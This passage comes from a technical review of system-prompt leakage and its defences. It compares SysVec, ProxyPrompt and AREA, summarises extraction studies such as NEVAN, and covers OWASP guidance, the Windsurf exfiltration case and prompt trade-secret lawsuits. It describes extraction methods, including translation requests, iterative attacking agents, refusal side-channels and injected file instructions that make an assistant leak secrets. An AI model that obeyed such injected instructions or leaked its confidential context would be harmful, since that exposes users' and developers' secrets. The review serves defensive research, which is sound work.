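Two further attacks assumed the attacker had both the model's weights and the soft prompt. The first replaced each vector with the nearest token and recovered almost nothing useful. The second, which was more successful, searched for readable text that would make the model give the same answers as the soft prompt. It recovered phrases such as "pirate accent" and "southern accent" among a lot of nonsense. Few outsiders would have this much access, but the search's information about the prompt came mainly from the model's answers to ordinary questions, so the results give some indication of what an inverter might find.

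### SysVec

SysVec, which Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *You Can’t Steal Nothing*, acts deeper inside the model. A model processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer passes a vector called the hidden state to the next. SysVec adds a learned vector v to the hidden state h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

The constant α sets the strength of the effect. The model's input then contains only the conversation, with no text prompt or soft prompt before it.

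To train v, the developer has the model answer each question once with the real system prompt and once without it. Training then adjusts v to make the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Training v requires the model's weights, and the application needs software that can change the hidden state during every request.

Cao and colleagues tested SysVec with five leaked custom-GPT prompts on Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each prompt, they generated 800 training questions and 200 test questions. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the extracted text to the real prompt from 1 to 10. On Llama-3 8B, the most successful attack scored 8.43 without a defence and 3.56 against SysVec. The model was almost as useful with SysVec (a score of 7.32) as with the text prompt (7.35), compared with 3.49 for no prompt. SysVec also cut the time to produce one token from 0.05–0.11 seconds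 to about 0.015 seconds, because the model no longer had to read the prompt.

The researchers also tested whether combining responses helps an attacker by comparing a single PLeak query with PLeak's usual method of taking the overlap between several responses. Each cell gives the leakage score for the single query, then for the overlap.

| Model | Text prompt | SysVec |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5.26 → 6.14 | 1.20 → 1.32 |
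| Llama-3 8B | 3.57 → 7.53 | 2.04 → 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.02 → 7.19 | 1.84 → 1.40 |

Taking the overlap helped greatly against text prompts but hardly at all against SysVec. According to Cao and colleagues, SysVec's responses to repeated attacks had similar meanings but different wording, so they shared only short runs of text. Matching strings therefore doesn't work here, but someone who combined the responses by meaning might still learn more from several than from one.

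### ProxyPrompt

Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026), in *ProxyPrompt*, also replace the text with a soft prompt, but they train it to produce a decoy when someone asks for the instructions. In simplified notation, the developer minimises

(1/|Q|) Σ_q∈Q L(f_p(q), f_s(q)) + L(f_s+e(a), d)

L measures the difference between two texts. The first part compares answers to ordinary questions q under the real prompt p and the soft prompt s, much as Prompt Obfuscation does. In the second part, a is a simple request for the instructions and d is the decoy, "Stop stealing the prompts!" The developer adds e, an instruction to comply with such requests, because the model might otherwise carry on with its task instead of reciting anything, leaving the training nothing to correct. The developer removes e before deployment.

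The researchers paired each of 88 prompts with three models of 3.8, 8 and 70 billion parameters, for a total of 264 pairs. They attacked each pair with 193 extraction queries and kept the answer that Zhang and colleagues' estimator ranked highest. They counted a leak if any sentence of the prompt and its closest match in that answer implied each other and had sufficiently similar embeddings.

ProxyPrompt protected 250 of the 264 pairs (94.7%), while the five-word filter protected 42.8%. The soft prompts kept 93% to 101% of the original prompts' performance. Without the decoy part of the training, protection fell to 214 pairs (81.1%).

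Zhuang and colleagues describe this reduced version as similar to Prompt Obfuscation, so its 50 leaks help interpret the result of the 105-query test. None of them reached the threshold of 90% of the prompt's tokens. By that measure alone, the reduced version would also have had a perfect score, even though nearly a fifth of the pairs disclosed the meaning of at least one sentence.

All 14 leaks from the full version came from classification prompts, 12 of which asked the model to judge the sentiment of a sentence. The leaked text gave the prompt's general purpose but no detailed instructions. The researchers suggest that the soft prompt may need to retain this purpose to work at all. Anyone could work out the purpose of a sentiment prompt anyway by submitting a few sentences and looking at the labels that come back.

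Researchers also tried ProxyPrompt on the most popular HuggingChat assistant, which generates images using a web address given in its prompt. They added a made-up commercial instruction to the prompt, and the attacks recovered none of the prompt's sentences. But the model presumably still has to write the address whenever it requests an image, so an interface that shows its raw output would reveal the address without an extraction query.

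### AREA and the LeakBench comparison

AREA leaves the system prompt in place, along with a written instruction not to reveal it, and inserts a soft prompt immediately after that instruction. Yang and colleagues designed it to counter attention drift, the low attention to the prohibition that they observed in successful attacks. The developer trains the soft prompt by minimising a weighted sum of three losses:

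λ_t L_t + λ_b L_b + λ_u L_u

L_t falls when the first token of the answer attends more to the prohibition than to the user's message. L_b falls when the model answers extraction queries with a fixed refusal sentence. L_u falls when the model's answers to ordinary questions stay close to those it would give without the defence. The weights λ set the balance between the three terms.

AREA's soft prompt has relatively little to learn, since the model still receives the original instructions. Training used 200 general questions and 20 extraction queries, and took about nine minutes per prompt on Llama-3.1 8B. On the same hardware, SysVec took 30 minutes and Prompt Obfuscation took 39. All three methods need access to the model's weights.

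Yang and colleagues compared the defences on LeakBench, which contains 50 system prompts based on real ones, 200 extraction queries for each of three open models, and about 5,000 ordinary queries. A language model scored the results from 1 to 10. Response utility measures how good an answer is and how well it follows the instructions. Functional consistency compares the answer with the undefended application's answer. These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B.

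| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Response utility | Functional consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Local Lookup, a written defence | 7.09 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| Prohibition written by GPT-4.1 | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| Prompt Obfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

The paper claims that AREA improves average usability by over 33% relative to Prompt Obfuscation and SysVec. Compared with a written prohibition alone, however, AREA lowers response utility from 7.64 to 7.13. For most developers, that loss would be small compared with the reduction in leakage from 6.14 to 1.40.

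SysVec's utility on LeakBench, 4.36, is far below the 7.32 its designers measured. Yang and colleagues argue that a limited set of example answers can't capture all the behaviour that a complex prompt produces. The two tests also used different prompts and slightly different versions of Llama, and SysVec's designers tailored their 800 training questions to each application. SysVec also leaked less on LeakBench (1.11) than in its designers' comparison on Llama-3 8B (2.94). The scores aren't strictly comparable, but SysVec may have captured less of the prompt on LeakBench, which could explain both differences because the model would have had less to follow and less to reveal.

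A test on three AI agents also suggests that complex prompts are hard to replace. Prompt Obfuscation preserved the behaviour of an agent with a short persona prompt, but did much worse on one with a long list of rules and was unreliable on one that searched documents. AREA kept all three working about as well as they did without a defence. (The agent software accepted only text, so the researchers converted both methods' soft prompts to the nearest usable tokens.)

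AREA's weakness is that the text is still there to leak. In one test, an attacking model revised its queries over 90 rounds, and the researchers selected its best results by comparing them with the true prompt. The leaked text's similarity to that prompt rose to about 0.67, roughly the same as in the main tests with only a written prohibition. Most of these leaks were paraphrases. This result is a worst case because a real attacker couldn't check leaks against the true prompt. An attacker who saw only the model's answers did less well, although leakage still rose slightly over the rounds.

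### What ordinary answers still reveal

None of the main leakage tests for these four defences included prompt inversion from many ordinary answers. Yang and colleagues deliberately exclude such attacks because, they argue, inversion mainly lets someone imitate an application's function. Jiang and colleagues tested PromptKeeper against inversion, but LeakBench uses only extraction queries, so it can't be used to compare how well vectors and PromptKeeper resist inversion.

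There is good reason to expect that vectors would offer little protection. A perfect replacement s for the prompt p would satisfy

Pr(r | s, q) = Pr(r | p, q)

for every ordinary question q and every answer r. An inverter that reads 64 answers would then receive exactly the same evidence from the vectors as from the text. The information bound on inversion gives the same result, because it depends on the answers and not on how the application stores its instructions. A replacement that imitates the prompt badly would give the inverter less to work with, but it would also give customers a worse product.

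In practice, replacement vectors don't reproduce the original prompt's effects perfectly, and the differences may be largest on questions unlike those used in training. A travel assistant whose vectors were trained on travel questions might describe itself differently than before, and ProxyPrompt's decoy might distort the description further. Output2prompt relies on such self-descriptions, so it could do worse against these defences, even if an inverter trained on answers to everyday questions did not.

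A fairly small experiment could settle this. Researchers could ask a model the same ordinary questions with the text prompt, with its vector replacement, and with no prompt as a baseline, then run the same inverter on all three sets of answers.

Until someone does this, the evidence supports the narrower claim that vectors make the prompt's exact wording very hard to extract. They may also hide rules that rarely affect an answer but that a direct request could otherwise reveal. If Marlow, the imaginary travel assistant, stored its instructions as vectors, a customer would struggle to make it quote them but could still work out its rules on hotels and reply length from its answers. A company that mainly fears its prompt being published would gain more from using vectors than one that fears a competitor copying its product.

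### Older models and rented ones

Most of these experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024. ProxyPrompt's tests included models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues ran AREA on models with up to 72 billion, where it still had the best balance of protection and usability. Even these are well behind the leading models of 2026. The prompts were also shorter than those of commercial chat assistants, which often run to thousands of words. One of the longer prompts in ProxyPrompt's tests had 834 tokens. The result for the agent with many rules suggests that findings on short prompts may not carry over to longer ones.

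Developers who rent a model through an interface usually can't use any of these defences, because they can send text but can't see the weights or submit their own vectors. Zhuang and colleagues say such developers would have to rely on the model's provider, which could offer a service that optimises prompts without exposing the weights. Yang and colleagues likewise assume that the company hosting the application runs the defence. Developers without access to the weights could instead use *PSM* (2025), which searches for protective wording using only the model's replies, but the model still reads the instructions as text.

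Even with full access, vectors make a prompt harder to maintain. A developer who changes one rule in the text must train the replacement again. Zhuang and colleagues partly solved this by converting only the confidential instructions and adding the others as ordinary text, which can change without further training. Nobody can proofread the vectors, so the developer has to check them by testing the application's behaviour. The researchers also warn that someone could use the same method to hide harmful instructions from oversight.

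## Keeping secrets and permissions outside the prompt

A developer can also assume that someone will eventually reconstruct the prompt, and build the application so that the reconstructed copy does little harm. To do this, the developer keeps credentials in a store on the server, enforces permissions in ordinary code, and gives each model only the instructions and data it needs.

This protection doesn't weaken as an outsider collects more sessions. If a random key K neither appears in nor affects anything the model reads, the model's answers carry no information about K. In the notation used for inversion, I(K; R_1, …, R_k) = 0 for any number of responses k.

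### The same assistant with its key in two places

Suppose Marlow shows customers walking routes from a paid mapping service that bills the owner of the access key. The developer could write the key into the system prompt and tell the model to include it in every map request. A few of the 1,200 applications in the survey had this fault, including a travel planner. Storing the prompt as vectors wouldn't fix it, because the model would still have to write out the key.

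In the other version, the key sits in a store that only a tool server can read. The tool server is an ordinary program that carries out requests for the model. When a customer asks for the way from a hotel to the station:

1. The model writes a request that contains the tool's name and the two places.
2. The tool server checks that the request belongs to a logged-in customer who is within the daily limit.
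3. The server fetches the key from the store and calls the mapping service.
4. The server returns only the route to the model.

The table shows what an outsider gains from a perfect copy of each prompt.

| Item | Key in the prompt | Key on the tool server |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow's tone, hotel rules and word limit | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the route tool and the inputs it takes | Yes | Yes |
| The map key | Yes, and it works from any computer until the developer cancels it | No |
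| Free map requests | As many as the mapping service allows | Only through Marlow, up to the daily limit |

If each account is limited to 50 routes a day, someone with 20 accounts could still get 1,000 a day at the developer's expense. But the developer can close those accounts without changing the key, and that person can't use the key for anything else.

Careless tool design can still expose the key. If the route tool accepts any web address instead of two place names, an attacker might get the server to send the key to a site they control. An error message from the mapping service could also contain the key, so the server shouldn't pass these messages to the model unedited.

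### Permissions and separate components

The same reasoning applies to permissions. Marlow's prompt might say "Show customers only their own bookings", but a persuasive message could get the model to ignore that. It is safer for the server to take the customer's identity from the login and return only that customer's bookings, even if the model requests someone else's.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, a guidance page from a community project that lists software security risks, gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt sets a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. According to the page, attackers who learn the limit can get around it, but this is true only if the model alone enforces it. If the bank's payment system rejects any transaction that would exceed $5,000, an attacker gains almost nothing by knowing the figure, so it doesn't need to be secret.

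A developer can also divide the work between several models. Marlow's chat model might receive the tone and hotel rules, while a separate model receives the refund policy and a single booking, and returns only "approve", "decline" or "refer to staff". Even a complete reconstruction of the chat prompt would then contain no refund rules. Each refund decision reveals at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, although a customer who saw enough decisions could still infer the policy.

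Using separate agents reduces what each leak contains but doesn't prevent leaks, as JustAsk's extractions from Claude Code's agents show. OWASP recommends separate agents mainly to limit access, with each one holding only the privileges its task requires.

### How well models keep a planted secret

In the NEVAN experiment, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested what happens when a developer puts a secret in the prompt. They obtained a code from 296 of 363 models overall, but the results differed greatly between older and newer models.

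The attack took little effort in most cases. The opening technique, a request for a translation, obtained the code from 116 models in one message, and a request for a simpler English version obtained it from 67 more. Together, these two requests worked on 62% of the 296 models. The attacking agent then worked unattended for about five and a half hours and obtained the code from another 59. After that, the researcher steered the agent through roughly 2,700 more conversations with the remaining models and obtained the code from only one.

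These are the results for five model families, counted from the study's list and leaving out models that the researchers discarded or added later.

| Family | Code obtained | Code not obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 14 | 0 |
| Gemini | 15 | 5 |
| Claude | 10 | 5 |
| Grok | 5 | 2 |

Among the Claude models, Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5 kept the code secret, while Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 revealed it. Grok 4.6 and 4.7 kept it, but Grok 4.5 did not. Every OpenAI model on the list from GPT-5.5 onwards kept it, including GPT-6 Astra. Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-5 kept the code and the later GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 did not. Still, the 82% figure probably overstates how easily this kind of attack works on the latest models from these companies.

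The code was also a meaningless string. The researchers didn't test whether a model would guard the same string more carefully if the prompt described it as the key to a customer database.

A model can leak a secret without printing it. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, did not reveal its code, but the researchers found differences in its refusals that might let an outsider confirm short pieces of it. A case-sensitive code of 16 letters and digits has 62^16, or about 5 × 10^28, possible values, but an outsider who could confirm one character at a time would need at most 62 × 16 = 992 guesses.

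*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar leak in harmless answers. Even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its other outputs carry some information about the secret's value. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning (repeated trial with rewards for success) extracted full US Social Security numbers from realistic agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that kept the code secret in NEVAN, so a model that resists a persuasive questioner can evidently still leak secrets through its other answers.

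Some private data has to reach the model, because an assistant can't discuss a customer's booking without seeing the booking details. But the developer can give the model only that customer's data, so that anything it leaks goes to the person who already owns it.

### What a leaked prompt adds to a weak permission

Two flaws in Windsurf, an AI code editor, help separate the harm done by disclosure from the harm done by weak permissions. Windsurf's assistant, Cascade, has a tool that reads web pages. The tool can also send data out by including it in the address of the page it requests. Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, a security researcher's report, demonstrated an attack that hid instructions in a source-code file. When a developer asked Cascade to analyse the file, those instructions could make it use the tool to send the developer's secrets to an outside site. The tool ran without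 asking the user for approval.

Reading Cascade's system prompt led the researcher to a second flaw. The prompt mentioned a tool for saving memories, and the researcher wondered whether the tool needed approval. It didn't, so an attacker could plant instructions that persisted in future conversations, as Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* explains.

Reading the prompt saved the researcher some searching, and it can do the same for an attacker. But even if the prompt had been hidden, anyone who found the tool by using the product could still have exploited the flaw. The security company Tenable (2025) reported the web-reading flaw to Windsurf in July 2025 and proposed requiring the user's approval for that tool. This would block the attack whether or not the attacker had read the prompt. By early September, Windsurf was still considering a solution and said it believed some protections were already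 in place.

Harm can also occur without any disclosure. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list the case of a Chevrolet dealership whose sales bot accepted an offer of $1 for a new Tahoe in 2023, after a customer told it to agree with everything. The customer didn't need to know any of the bot's prompt. If the bot could have completed the sale, only a price check outside the model would have reliably stopped it.

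### OWASP's guidance

OWASP takes the same position in its 2025 page, advising developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. It also notes that users will almost certainly work out many of an application's restrictions even if they never see the prompt's exact wording, which fits the results on inversion. It mainly recommends moving sensitive data to systems the model can't access directly, checking outputs with an independent system, and enforcing permissions in predictable, auditable code.

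The current edition, which OWASP (2026) released on 3 August, replaces "System Prompt Leakage" with a broader entry, "Hidden Context Exposure". According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, the entry also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy documents and anything else the application gives the model without showing the user. Developers should assume that "hidden context is discoverable". The severity ranges from informative to critical, depending on what the context contains.

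Tool descriptions can be as revealing as the prompt. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from the security-training company SecureFlag, describes an attacker who obtains only the names and parameters of an application's tools. These include no password, but the attacker can use them to choose what to target next. SecureFlag recommends showing the model only the tools each task needs and leaving access rules out of the tool descriptions.

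Hidden context ranks eighth in the new list, one place lower than prompt leakage did in 2025. Excessive agency, which covers models with more power to act than they should have, rose from sixth to third. A vote among practitioners makes up three-quarters of the ranking's weight, and 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, make up the rest. The ranking therefore mostly reflects expert opinion, though according to Invicti the vote and the incidents matched most clearly on the rise of excessive agency.

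Part of the 2025 advice, that developers avoid using system prompts to control the model's behaviour where possible, is hard to follow literally because controlling behaviour is what a system prompt is for. A friendly tone, unlike a spending limit, is hard to enforce in code. A more workable test is to ask what would happen if the model ignored a given instruction. The rule that Marlow should be cheerful can stay in the prompt because nobody loses money if the model ignores it, but a rule about who may cancel a booking belongs in code.

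### The case for publishing the prompt

Once a prompt contains no credentials and enforces no permissions, a company can consider publishing it. Anthropic publishes the core prompts of its Claude chat models, though not every version in use, and xAI has published a prompt for Grok.

Much of what the public knows about other prompts comes from enthusiasts. in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek news report that draws on the *Washington Post*, describes how Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, persuaded the most popular chatbots to reveal their instructions, which ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot. Anthropic and xAI have released prompts, so the report's claim that AI companies don't publish them is too sweeping.

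Some of the rules are odd. OpenAI's programming tool Codex has an instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI apparently added it after users noticed that ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Other rules are politically important. After Grok produced antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI removed an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok now also has an instruction not to rely on Elon Musk's views when someone asks for its opinion on a controversial subject.

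These examples make a good case for publishing system prompts. A company can change how a chatbot answers millions of people by editing a few lines, without retraining the model, and users who can't read those lines can't tell a deliberate policy from a quirk of the model. Researchers can also check their reconstructions against a published prompt. If a reconstruction differs from it, the product may be running on a different prompt.

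Developers keep system prompts secret for three main reasons. A competitor with the prompt can copy the product more cheaply, and the prompt may have taken a lot of paid work to write. JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* reports that the medical-AI company OpenEvidence, in its lawsuit against a competitor, called such instructions "a proprietary and extremely valuable asset for any AI company". Developers also worry that publication would expose their safety rules. SecureFlag warns that attackers may use disclosed rules to work out how to evade refusals and content filters.

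The risk of revealing safety rules depends on how specific they are. Someone who learns that Claude must not reproduce song lyrics gains very little, because they could find that out with one request. An exact list of the phrases that trigger a fraud check would help an attacker much more, but a developer could keep that list in a separate filter and publish the rest.

The commercial arguments for secrecy are stronger for a small company whose product is mostly a good prompt on a rented model. Even then, secrecy protects less than it seems to, since most of the applications in the surveys leaked their prompts. Still, it probably deters casual copying and delays a determined competitor, who can't be sure that a reconstruction is complete or current.

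### Prompts as trade secrets

A company that can't keep its prompt hidden may try to protect it in court. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has value because others can't readily obtain it by proper means. Reverse engineering, which means working out how a legitimately obtained product functions, counts as a proper means.

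OpenEvidence tested this argument in February 2025, when it sued Pathway Medical, another medical-AI company, and its co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie had repeatedly tried to make its system disclose the prompt, and quoted him as seeking "a copy of [OpenEvidence's] full prompt with exemplars". Bloomberg Law reported that OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to gain access. The suit included trade-secret, computer-fraud and breach-of-contract claims.

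Pathway called the case meritless and asked the court to dismiss it in June 2025, arguing that OpenEvidence hadn't alleged access to any nonpublic information and that questioning a system through its public interface was lawful reverse engineering. If the credentials were stolen, that defence would be weaker, because Pathway would have gained access improperly.

Lawyers also doubted that the prompt was secret enough. One told Law360, in *Trade Secrets Emerge As Path For Cos. To Protect AI Works*, that defendants would question whether anything a system reveals after a few queries is secret. The high leak rates in the surveys support that argument. They might also help a company that could show it had gone well beyond the usual one-line prohibition, since its precautions would look more reasonable by comparison.

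The court never decided the question. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was suing separately, bought Pathway. In October 2025, OpenEvidence withdrew its case against Pathway without prejudice, which means it may bring the claims again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue those allegations in the Doximity case instead. A third suit, against Veracity Health, ended in a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

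OpenEvidence has since dropped its trade-secret claims against Doximity too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access* reports that Judge Richard Stearns allowed OpenEvidence's claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment to proceed, along with Doximity's counterclaims, which include false advertising and defamation. The fraud and contract claims mainly concern how Doximity gained access and what terms it had accepted, so the court can probably resolve them without deciding whether a system prompt can be a trade secret.
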